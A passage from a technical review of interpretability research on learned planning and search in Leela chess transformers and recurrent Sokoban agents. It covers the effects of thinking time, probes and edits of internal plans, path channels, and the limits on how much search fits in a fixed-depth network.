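The final layer's probabilities were further from this training target than layer 13's in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but closer in over 90% of solved ones. The two groups differ by definition in whether the final layer gets the move right, so comparing them is a poor measure of the final layer's overall value. Playing strength is a better measure, and the final layer adds 598 rating points.

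The team also ran the full engine at different search budgets, measured in nodes (positions in the search tree). With one node, the engine plays the move with the highest policy probability. They compared the normal engine with one that takes its move probabilities from layer 13, and counted a puzzle as solved if the engine played the correct first move.

| Nodes | Forgotten puzzles, normal engine | Forgotten puzzles, policy from layer 13 | Solved puzzles, policy from layer 13 |
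|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The zero in the first row follows from the definition of a forgotten puzzle. Eight nodes are enough to recover more than half of them. The correct move still has a median probability of 15.9% at the output, so the search soon tries it, and the network then evaluates the resulting position. T82's average estimate of the chance of winning rises from 21.6% in the puzzle position to 75.6% after the correct move. Like the policy, the value output therefore mostly misses the win in the puzzle position, but it detects the win once the move has been played.

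The final layer increases the search needed to solve these puzzles. The normal engine needs 32 nodes to solve about as many as the layer 13 version solves with eight. The normal engine's returns to extra search are steep on these puzzles but flat on the solved ones, where it stays within 0.02 percentage points of 100% at every search budget.

### Strength at the output and computation inside

A test that looked only at T82's moves would count all 8,648 forgotten puzzles as failures, the same as puzzles in which the network never ranked the winning move first. The strength of a network's output can therefore understate what its layers compute. One possible reason a performance curve stays flat is that later layers override a correct answer found by earlier ones.

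It is less certain how common such overrides are. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but they ran the steering and look-ahead experiments only on T82. They did not identify which components of the final layers carry out the override. The Stockfish terms are stand-ins for whatever T82 represents, and they evaluate a position only one move ahead, so "safety" may be an approximate name for the preference that steering weakens.

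Unlike most modern language models, all of Leela's transformers rescale their lists in the way described above. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the override depends on this design, on chess or on neither. The paper does cite studies of language models in which a correct answer was readable in the middle layers and late layers replaced it, for example after the prompt had included false examples.

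## Sokoban agents that do better with time to think

Unlike T82, the recurrent Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied can use extra time without a search program around it. It also holds a plan that steers its moves, so wherever extra time stops improving its performance, returns are flat even though the network plans.

### One wrong push

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid of floor and wall squares and pushes boxes onto targets, but can't pull them. A box pushed into a corner that is not a target is therefore stuck, and the level is lost. Other mistakes are harder to see. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, their agent starts by pushing a box one square to the right. While pushing a second box toward its target, it then blocks a third box's route, which makes the level unsolvable. When the agent waits six steps before moving, it deals with the second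 box first, which leaves room for the other two.

Guez and colleagues released the levels that most later studies use. Each is a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and a border of walls. The *unfiltered* levels come straight from a random generator. The *medium* set contains only levels that a small network failed in ten attempts. This network solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels, even though the team wiped its recurrent state before every move. The *hard* set contains 3,332 levels that a larger network, trained on both easier sets, also failed in ten attempts. Thinking time probably helps more on the medium levels than on levels picked at random, because the network that failed them could not carry any computation from one move to the next.

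### Three layers, run three times

Guez and colleagues call their design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The two numbers in DRC(3,3) stand for its three layers and for the three times it runs through them per move. Each layer keeps a list of numbers for every square of the grid, and learned gates control how much of the old list survives each update. If $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the level at move $t$, $s_t$ the recurrent state and $f$ one run through the three layers, then

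$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1},\, i_t),\, i_t),\, i_t)$$

The picture goes into every layer on every run, and the last layer's output feeds back into the first.

Each layer updates a square from that square and its eight neighbors, so detailed information travels one square per layer, or nine squares per move. A coarse summary of the whole grid travels faster. A box's route around several walls can be longer than nine squares, which is one reason extra computation might help.

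Leela's networks learned from the results of a search, but this network learned by trial and error, and nothing in the system predicts what the board will look like after a move. Researchers call this *model-free* reinforcement learning. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the agent receives 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. As in BT4's self-play, training makes a move more likely when it turns out better than the network's estimate of the reward still to come.

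### Recognising a planner by its behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged planning by what an agent does, without looking at its internal workings. They expected a planner to generalise easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra thinking time.

DRC(3,3) generalised well, even from limited training data. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unfiltered levels it had not seen before. Although it had trained only on levels with four boxes, its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move.

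Good generalisation is not unique to planners that use time, though. A large feed-forward network, which keeps no state between moves, solved 96% of the same unseen levels. The thinking-time test is stricter, because such a network would choose the same move after any wait. This strictness is awkward in a case that Guez and colleagues raise. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. If that network ran in a single pass, it would fail the thinking-time test however good the imitation was.

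### Six steps of waiting

Guez and colleagues tested whether extra time to compute helped their agent by blocking its actions for up to ten steps at the start of each level. They ran five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the success rate rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose state has no grid layout, did not improve, even though it also carried its state through the extra steps.

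Taufeeque and colleagues measured the effect of thinking time in more detail. They trained DRC(3,3) on 900,000 unfiltered levels for about two billion steps and tested it on a separate set of 50,000 medium levels. It solved 76.6% with no thinking steps and about 81% with six, a gain of 4.7 points. The solve rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

The average combines gains and losses. With six thinking steps, 6.9% of all levels changed from failed to solved, and 2.2% changed from solved to failed. These are about 29% of the agent's earlier failures and about 3% of its earlier successes. In another 5.3% of levels, the agent still succeeded but collected less reward. In one of these, the agent without thinking steps pushes the boxes in a convenient order, while the agent with them starts with a different box and has to walk back.

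The levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. In levels that only the waiting agent solved, the agent without a wait put its first box on a target about four steps too early. Time to think seems to help mainly by preventing such greedy moves. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the number of thinking steps a level needed was only weakly related to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. This is evidence against the agent searching the way A\* does, but different levels could be hard for a search that uses other rules of thumb.

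Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, an eighth as long. It solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. They also tested it on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels with zero to five thinking steps, and it solved more of both with thinking steps than without. This benefit appeared early in training, at about the same time as the plan they found inside the network.

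They also trained two other versions for 100 million steps each. DRC(9,1) has nine different layers, while DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times, so five thinking steps add 45 layer updates to either one. With those extra steps, DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels and DRC(1,9) only 0.8% more, although Bush and colleagues found evidence of a plan in DRC(1,9) too. DRC(1,9) has fewer parameters and was weaker overall, solving 84.9% of unseen levels compared with 94.2%. The same amount of extra computation can therefore give a clear gain in one network and almost none in another, even when both appear to plan.

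### Walking in circles to gain time

Standard Sokoban has no wait action, so it is not obvious why the network would have learned to make use of waiting. Taufeeque and colleagues think it learned to give itself extra time. Their agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. They call this *pacing* and counted 13,702 cycles on medium levels. Most of these cycles began within the first five steps.

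If the agent paces to gain computing time, a forced wait should make pacing unnecessary. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. In another test, when the agent was about to begin a cycle, the team instead gave it as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. The network's internal plan also improves faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them.

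As a further check, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could choose to wait. The penalty for a move was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for a wait was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the agent. Agents with a smaller wait penalty waited more often, but the total number of steps spent in cycles, including waits, stayed roughly the same. The agents had therefore replaced walking in circles with waiting, as one would expect if the cycles served only to gain time. The comparison is imperfect because the share of medium levels solved ranged from about 60% to 70% across these agents. Taufeeque and colleagues treat this as similar performance, but the difference is twice as large as the gain from six thinking steps.

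An agent with no forced thinking steps already gets some extra time by pacing, so the measured gain of 4.7 points from forced steps understates how much the agent depends on extra time.

The network also gets time to think during ordinary moves, because it carries its state from one move to the next. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, 2026) measured this effect with agents similar to DRC that run through their layers once per move. Some agents carried their state between moves, and others started afresh each time. The researchers kept the computation per move roughly constant by making shallower networks wider or by running more blocks side by side in each layer.

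Agents with a carried state reached their best results with two to four layers. Agents without one needed eight layers under the smallest budget, were still improving at 16 under the largest, and performed worse throughout. A probe showed that an agent with four layers begins a level with a more complete plan than an agent with two, but the shallower agent catches up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. Returns to depth are flat beyond four layers partly because these agents can continue the computation while they walk.

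### When more time does not help

The gain from thinking also changes during training. Taufeeque and colleagues compared eight thinking steps with none at many points and found that most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little more until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They suggest that the agent learns better rules for when to think on medium levels, so a forced wait adds less. The agent also fails fewer medium levels as it improves, from about half after 100 million steps to under a quarter at the end, which leaves fewer that extra thinking could help it solve.

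They then tried the network on human-designed levels, many of them larger than 10 by 10. Its original output stage accepts only one grid size, so they replaced it with simple probes that read the next move from the last layer. They gave the network up to 128 thinking steps, in powers of two. The table shows some of the 23 level collections.

| Level collection | Levels | Solved with no thinking steps | Best result | Thinking steps at best result |
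|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 2 |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Simple sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 62.3% | 16 |
| Howard's 1st set | 100 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Xsokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 128 |
| Mas Sasquatch | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

No number of thinking steps improved the result on 12 of the 23 collections, and the network couldn't solve a single level in six of these. The gains on the other collections were often small. The gain on Xsokoban came from one level that the network solved only after 128 thinking steps. The network solved another level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more.

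Taufeeque and colleagues also built a series of zig-zag levels, in which the agent has the simple but long task of moving boxes from left to right through a winding series of lanes. The network solves every level up to 15 by 15 and fails at 16 by 16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it gets, so lack of time cannot be the only cause. It takes the boxes through some of the lanes but does not find the rest of the route. The network may be unable to hold such a long route, having trained on levels with an 8 by 8 interior, or the substitute output stage may fail on large grids. Someone who tested only the 16 by 16 level would find completely flat returns, even though the network solves the same puzzle one size smaller.

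The benefit of extra computation can also level off when an agent searches explicitly. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) gave a Sokoban agent a learned model of the game in which to try out moves before making a real one. In one illustrated position, the agent imagines four lines of play and then follows one with a high predicted return. With 19 imagined steps before each real move, it solved 95% of levels after 50 million training steps. Agents trained and tested with nine imagined steps did about as well.

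### Running past the training length

The slight drop beyond 16 thinking steps resembles a problem that researchers know from recurrent networks trained on puzzles with a single correct answer. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, studied networks of the form

$$f(x; m) = h\bigl(r^{m}(p(x))\bigr)$$

where $p$ encodes the puzzle $x$, the block $r$ runs $m$ times, and $h$ reads out the answer. The number of runs is fixed in training, but a user can raise it afterwards to tackle larger puzzles. Earlier networks of this kind learned on 9 by 9 mazes and could solve some of 13 by 13. When they ran much longer, their output fell apart, which Bansal and colleagues call *overthinking*.

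Extra runs can make a network worse if it sees the puzzle only at the start, because errors that build up in its state can erase part of the problem. Bansal and colleagues therefore feed the puzzle into the block again on every run. Performance can also decline if training scores the answer only after a fixed number of runs, because the network can learn steps that work only at a particular point in the sequence. To prevent this, they run the block a random number of times, then train the network to reach the solution from that state within another random number of runs. With both changes, networks trained on 9 by 9 mazes solved 201 by 201 mazes. DRC already receives the picture on every run, which may be why its decline is so mild.

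Later papers looked for the causes inside the networks. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) points out that nothing in the original design controls the size of the internal state. If each run made the state 10% larger, it would grow about 17-fold in 30 runs and more than a trillion-fold in 300. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) found that networks make better use of extra runs on hard problems if they settle into the same final state from any starting state.

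A network can produce a correct answer before its state is stable. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) describes a network whose answer to a maze stays correct once it has solved it. The network solved none of 32 mazes when the researchers froze each pixel of its state as soon as that pixel's answer appeared, but it solved all 32 when they froze each pixel four runs later. A network may therefore need extra runs to stabilize an answer that can already be read from its state.

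Several of these remedies push the network toward a state that further runs don't change. Once such a network has solved a puzzle, its returns to more computation are flat by design. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that an unchanging state would be the wrong goal for a task such as simulating a grid of cells that changes at every step, because the correct answer changes too.

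Transformers that repeat the same layers show similar limits. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), extra repeats let such models solve problems more complex than those in training, but a model trained with varying numbers of repeats stopped improving beyond about 15. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a finite "extrapolation window" in which repeating the layers more times than in training helps.

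Improvement with extra computation doesn't prove that a network searches. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) examined maze networks that improve with extra runs. One roughly imitates dead-end filling, a method that closes off every dead end until only the solution remains. Like dead-end filling, the network failed on mazes with loops. Dead-end filling takes more steps on larger mazes, but it never compares routes, so it isn't search in the sense used here. The researchers found no clear evidence of any learned algorithm in the many other networks they trained.

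### Learning when to stop

Pacing gives an agent indirect control over how long it thinks, and newer agents have direct control. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) showed on 31 tasks that a network can perform better by running a block more times, without added parameters. The networks in that paper used a fixed number of runs for every decision. In *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, November 2026), the network decides when to stop. After each run, up to a limit of eight, it computes a probability of stopping, and the agent acts once this exceeds one half. The task reward trains the stopping decision together with the choice of action, and a small penalty discourages long computation.

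If one decision in ten needs eight runs and the others need one, an agent that can tell them apart and vary its number of runs uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 runs on average and gets every decision right. Salla and Stepputtis prove that any schedule that uses the same average number of runs but ignores the situation must lose some reward. *Looped Actor* (2026) proves a related result, that the computational advantage of an agent that varies its number of runs grows without bound as the problems get larger. Both proofs concern idealised cases, and a real agent has to learn which decisions are hard.

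Across 12 tasks, which did not include Sokoban, the agent averaged 3.3 runs per decision. On seven tasks it earned more than the best agent with a fixed number of runs, though only three of those differences were statistically significant. It tied on one task and did worse on four, including two where one run per decision was best. In FourRooms, a navigation task, it did worse than a fixed-depth agent with the same average number of runs under all 20 training settings tested.

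Salla and Stepputtis also tested whether the agent needs the runs it chooses to make. On the nine tasks where it beat the fixed agent with the same eight-run limit, they cut its longest computations to a single run, which lowered its reward by 0.089 on average. Cutting an equal number of randomly chosen decisions to a single run lowered it by 0.043. Most of this difference arose because the longest computations lost more runs, and it shrank to 0.012 when the researchers removed the same number of runs in both cases. The agent's choices therefore match its need for computation only loosely.

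Raising the limit above eight would not change any decision where the trained agent already stops earlier. A test that only raised the limit could therefore show flat returns even on tasks where cutting the computation short lowers the reward.

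## How the Sokoban networks build a plan

The rising solve rate suggests that DRC uses thinking steps to plan, but it does not show what the network computes during them. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues, and Bush and colleagues in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, each read a plan from the network's state and then edited the state to see whether the boxes moved differently. A later study by Taufeeque's team traced the weights that build the plan.

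### A map of future pushes

Both teams used probes that take the numbers the network keeps for one square of the grid. The probe predicts which direction a box will next leave that square, or that no box will leave it again. Applying the probe to every square gives a map of arrows, which usually join into routes from boxes to targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues report an F1 score of 86.4% for this probe on hard levels. (F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of actual pushes that the probe identifies.) Bush and colleagues used a smaller probe with 160 parameters, which scored between 91% and 93% for each of the four directions when applied to the second layer of their network. Given only the square's contents, the same probe scored zero on three directions and 31% on the fourth, so the network must have computed most of the information the probe uses.

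DRC seems to store a map rather than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten, and these did only modestly better than probes that saw the raw level. The map still meets the first condition for a causally represented plan, because the definition lets the probe use a future board position to work out the action taken there. The map does not give the order in which the boxes move. A separate probe that predicts which box moves next has an F1 score of 74.2%.

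The plan reaches far ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicts over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. The median solution to a training level takes 30 steps, so 50 steps covers the whole solution for most ordinary levels. The plan grows longer and more accurate with each thinking step. When Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps and applied the probes after each of the 15 runs through the layers, the probes' F1 score rose over the runs in all three layers.

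Bush and colleagues then built levels in which the right first move depends on a distant part of the level. One box stands next to a target in the only entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearby box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them.

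| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

In the longest corridors, the probes show the agent's planned path starting at the far end and growing back toward the entrance over several runs. When the path reaches the entrance, the plan for the nearby box changes, and the agent pushes that box out of the way instead. Each extra thinking step lets the agent handle a corridor about four squares longer.

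### Editing the plan

To test whether the network uses this map, both teams also changed the state. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest edit that brings the probe's score for a chosen direction up to a set level:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers for a square, $p$ is the probe's weights for the chosen direction, and $\alpha$ is the target score, which is 30 for box directions. The edit also sets the scores of the other directions to zero. It succeeds if the box then moves in the chosen direction.

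| Probe used for the edit | Success, average | Success, best of three directions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target fills next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average covers 24,000 edits on hard levels, and the best case covers 8,000 situations. In each situation, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck in an obvious way. They introduced this measure because the network seemed to resist edits that would push a box into a dead end. However, three independent attempts that each worked 49% of the time would produce at least one success in 87% of cases, so the best-case figure doesn't show that dead ends explain the failures.

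Another explanation is that the team edited only the square where the box stood. The rest of the map still held the old route, and when the edits stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

Bush and colleagues edited whole routes in 400 handmade levels. In 200 of them the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in the other 200 it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and an arrow to the start of the long one. With edits to the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. Edits with random probes of the same size worked in 28% and 4%. These levels are much simpler than the hard ones, but the two experiments together leave little doubt that the map guides where the agent pushes the boxes.

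### One box, two routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same DRC(3,3) network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read its plan without a probe. Each of the network's three layers outputs 32 numbers per square. One of these numbers, taken across the whole grid, is a *channel*, so there are 96 channels. After inspecting all of them, the team labelled 59 as *path channels*. Twenty represent box pushes, ten represent the agent's own moves, and the rest combine several directions. A high value on a square in a box-down channel means the network plans to push a box down from that square.

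An idealised level has a box on A1 and a target on D4. Walls leave two routes open for the box, and the agent can get behind it wherever it needs to. The arrows show the pushes along each route.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box ↓ → | → | → | ↓ |
| **2** | ↓ | wall | wall | ↓ |
| **3** | ↓ | wall | wall | ↓ |
| **4** | → | → | → | target |

The network first marks the ends of the routes. The weights that process the picture raise the values next to the objects they detect. On A1, the down and right channels become active. Near the target, the down channel becomes active on D3 and the right channel on C4, because a push in that direction from either square lands the box on the target.

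The routes then grow from both ends. A *kernel* is the small grid of weights a layer uses to combine a square with its neighbors, and the team found kernels that copy a value one square along its own direction. In the down channels, one kernel extends the plan forward from A1 to A2 and A3, while another extends it backward from D3 to D2 and D1. Other kernels copy values from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the route turn right at A4. The straight kernels have larger weights than the turning ones, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot go straight. Together these kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, although the network was not trained to predict that.

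If a wall stands on C1, the right-hand route from A1 runs into it, and the network writes a negative value there in the right channel. The kernel that normally extends routes backward also removes this one, by carrying the negative value to B1 and then to A1. The right channel weakens on the box's square, and the downward route remains.

The team demonstrated this pruning on a 20 by 20 level. A route growing back from the target went straight up at a junction, turned along a wall and reached a dead end. Negative values spread from the dead end back toward the junction, and the route then grew in the other direction and met the one coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the dead end positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this edit at moments, taken from 512 levels, when a planned push had suddenly faded next to a negative value.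 The edit stopped the fading in 85% of cases in the channels that hold distant moves, and in 49% in the channels that hold moves up to about ten steps away, where negative values also have other uses.

Without the wall on C1, both routes survive and the network has to choose. The short-range channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square. Leaving out the network's gates and other inputs, the value $a_d$ for direction $d$ changes on each run roughly as

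$$a_d \leftarrow 0.5\,a_d - 0.2\sum_{e\neq d} a_e$$

where 0.5 and 0.2 are approximate average weights at the end of training. Suppose that on A1 the down channel starts at 1.0 and the right channel at 0.9. The gap between them is then 5% of their sum, and each run multiplies that percentage by $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3. It grows to 12%, 29% and 67%, and on the fourth run the right channel's value falls below zero. In a real level of this kind, the network settled on one direction by its sixth run. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the down and right channels, both routes stayed active.

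The long-range channels, which hold distant moves, don't compete in this way. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in a long-range channel and moves it to a short-range one after the earlier push is done.

Finally, the network copies the box's route, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand, into the channels for the agent's own moves. It then extracts the next step from these channels.

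The experiments support the labels. Wiping the path channels' memory before each move reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Wiping only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the probe's best-case figure of 82.5%. Four more networks trained from different random starts also had path channels, extension kernels and inhibition between directions.

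### Routes that fade

The mechanism also explains DRC's flat returns on zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a route's values shrink as the route gets longer and disappear after about 10 to 15 squares in a very large level. Training on small grids had not required stronger weights. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the state by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25.

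The original network was planning in these levels, but more thinking steps could not help because the route faded as fast as it grew and never reached the other end. A larger multiplier is not always better. At 1.4, on a 40 by 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the values elsewhere changed chaotically.

### Is it search?

The two teams disagree about whether this process is search. Under the 2024 paper's definition, search must pick the best of several plans by value. Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They conclude that their agent's procedure resembles a two-directional search that extends many routes in parallel.

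Growth from both ends satisfies only the first part of the definition of search. It produces several partial plans, but a network that grew a single route for each box would show the same pattern. The corridor results have the same limit, since any process that spreads from square to square needs more time for a longer corridor. (The growth from both ends is also easy to miss with probes. AI agents that Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave the same research question and a trained network recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average, but not this one.)

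Revised plans are better evidence. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few runs it switched to a longer route. In another level it planned to send two boxes to the same target, although one of them could go nowhere else, and then redirected the other. In both levels the network rejected a plan because of a predicted consequence, which is a form of evaluation. But it considers one plan after another and drops those that fail, so these examples don't show it choosing the best of several workable plans.

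When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept the longer one. A network that kept comparing routes by length would have switched every time. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them.

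The 2024 paper's tentative conclusion that DRC does not search rests mostly on missing evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans change over time, but they found no sign of several plans at once or of a mechanism that compared their values. A probe on the whole state explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's own estimate of future reward, but it was probably just counting the squares the agent would still step on, since each step lowers the reward. Probes on single squares did much worse, and their output showed no pattern that matched the values of different plans.

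The weak correlation between the number of thinking steps on a level and the number of positions A\* examines is no better as evidence against search. A\* always extends the partial solution with the lowest estimated total cost, and each position it counts is an arrangement of the whole board. DRC grows routes for several boxes at once, so there was little reason to expect the two numbers to correlate strongly, even if DRC searches.

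The 2025 study revised the earlier account. In the level with two open routes, it found that the network represents both at once and the stronger one suppresses the other, so the network generates several plans and selects one. It remains unclear whether the strength of a route is a value. The study argues that it resembles one, because targets add positive values, obstacles add negative ones, and both spread along the route.

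Researchers tested what this value measures by giving DRC two half-finished routes for one box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. DRC chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. DRC therefore usually finds short routes because they join up sooner, not because it compares their lengths. This is at odds with its training, in which it lost points for every extra step.

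Whether DRC searches depends on what counts as evaluating an outcome. Blocked routes lose their strength, so the network does check whether a route reaches the target. When two routes both reach it, the network picks the one with the stronger values, which depend mostly on how early the route was completed and how straight it is. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, finds shortest paths in a similar way, spreading outward one square at a time and stopping when it first reaches the target. Under the stricter definition, breadth-first search doesn't rank plans by value, and DRC only partly does.

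DRC appears to run a crude search for each box's route. Nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions to a level, with an order for the boxes and a target for each, and some of its mistakes suggest that it doesn't. In one training level, it put a box on a target, removed it to make room for another box, and repeated this without end. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason, and they cannot yet explain how the network switches between boxes.

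The 2025 study presents DRC as proof that learned optimizers that act as agents exist, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. That claim depends on treating route strength as an explicitly represented objective. The case for doing so is incomplete, because the preference for short routes comes from how fast they grow and is not represented anywhere.

### The same puzzle without a memory

Both teams also looked for plans in a *ResNet*, a feed-forward network that keeps no state between moves, so extra thinking steps cannot change how well it plays.

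Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet with nine blocks of layers for as long as DRC(3,3). It solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC, despite having more parameters (3.07 million against 1.29 million). A probe for box directions that read all its layers together had an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the score for DRC, and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The plan did not improve as the agent moved through a level, because the network had to rebuild it from scratch for every picture. It did improve within a single pass, as probes on single layers got better through the early and middle layers and reached 63.9%.

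The introduction to that paper describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but the experiments only show that a probe can predict the moves. No edit tested whether the ResNet uses the plan, so it is unknown whether this network meets the second condition for a causally represented plan.

Bush and colleagues ran the missing test on a different ResNet, with 24 blocks. Their probes for box directions improved up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent's moves up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the agent can get them there. Pictures of the plan after each block look much like pictures of DRC's plan over time, with routes growing from both ends and changing when two boxes head for the same target. In two of the four levels shown, the plan was complete by the tenth block.

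They then edited the state as they had with DRC, but made the edits four times as large. Edits after the first block reliably made the agent take the longer route, both when it walked and when it pushed a box. In later blocks, edits to the agent's path worked better than edits to a box's route, as expected if the network had already settled the boxes' routes.

This is good evidence of planning with flat returns. The 24-block network meets both conditions for a causally represented plan, and extra time cannot change its move. No experiment has yet shown that Leela's T82 meets both conditions. Bush and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it comes from one network and handmade levels with two obvious routes. The edits also worked best after the first block, although the probes read the plan more accurately from later ones. Bush and colleagues think that the network drafts its plan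 in the first block and refines it afterwards. But an edit that early might instead change how later blocks represent the level, for example by making the short route look blocked. The network would then still be planning, but the edited numbers would not be the plan.

The evidence that the ResNet searches internally is much weaker. The pictures of changing routes come from four levels, and nobody has traced the network's weights or tested whether it represents two workable routes and picks one.

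## How much search fits in one pass through a transformer

The experiments on Leela's networks showed that they look ahead, but not whether their layers also compare lines of play. Counting positions shows how large a search a network of that size could fit in one pass. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, shows what a network with a fixed number of layers could do if its input kept growing.

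### Counting positions

A position has about 30 legal moves. If we again count each player's turn as one move, a complete tree has about $30^3 = 27{,}000$ final positions after three moves and $30^6 = 729$ million after six. The mate in the knight-sacrifice puzzle comes on the third move, so it is one of about 27,000 final positions.

T82 passes 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares from one layer to the next, or 49,152 in all. If it stored each position in the simplest way, with one number per square, it would have room for 768 positions and nothing else, while the complete tree already has 900 after two moves. Better packing would help, because neighboring positions in a tree differ by only one move and a single number can hold several small facts. But no packing could fit the complete tree after six moves, when it has nearly 15,000 positions for every number in the layer.

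One pass also does too little arithmetic to search 729 million positions. Leela-CF's 7.6 billion operations per pass would allow about ten per position, too few to look at all 64 squares even once.

A search program avoids the storage problem by examining lines one after another and storing only the current line and the best result so far. A 15-layer network has too few successive steps for that, so it must examine its lines at the same time, and they have to share the numbers in each layer.

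The number of layers limits how far ahead an unrolled search can look, and the width limits how many lines it can follow. In the most direct design, each layer extends every line by one move. After that, each layer carries the evaluations back by one move, keeping the best reply at each point. Looking six moves ahead this way takes six layers to extend the lines and six to carry the evaluations back, which leaves three of T82's 15 layers for reading the position, evaluating the endpoints and producing the output.

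Seven moves would take 14 layers, and Cruz found that the seventh move is close to the limit of T82's look-ahead. The match may be a coincidence, because T82 does not seem to follow this schedule. Information about the third move builds up on its square only around layer 10.

The number of lines depends on how many moves the search considers at each turn.

| Moves considered at each turn | Endpoints after three moves | Endpoints after six moves |
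|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27,000 | 729,000,000 |
| 5 | 125 | 15,625 |
| 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |

With the simple storage scheme, three moves per turn would just fit into T82's 768 slots, but five would need far more. Any search inside a 15-layer network must therefore be very selective if it looks several moves ahead.

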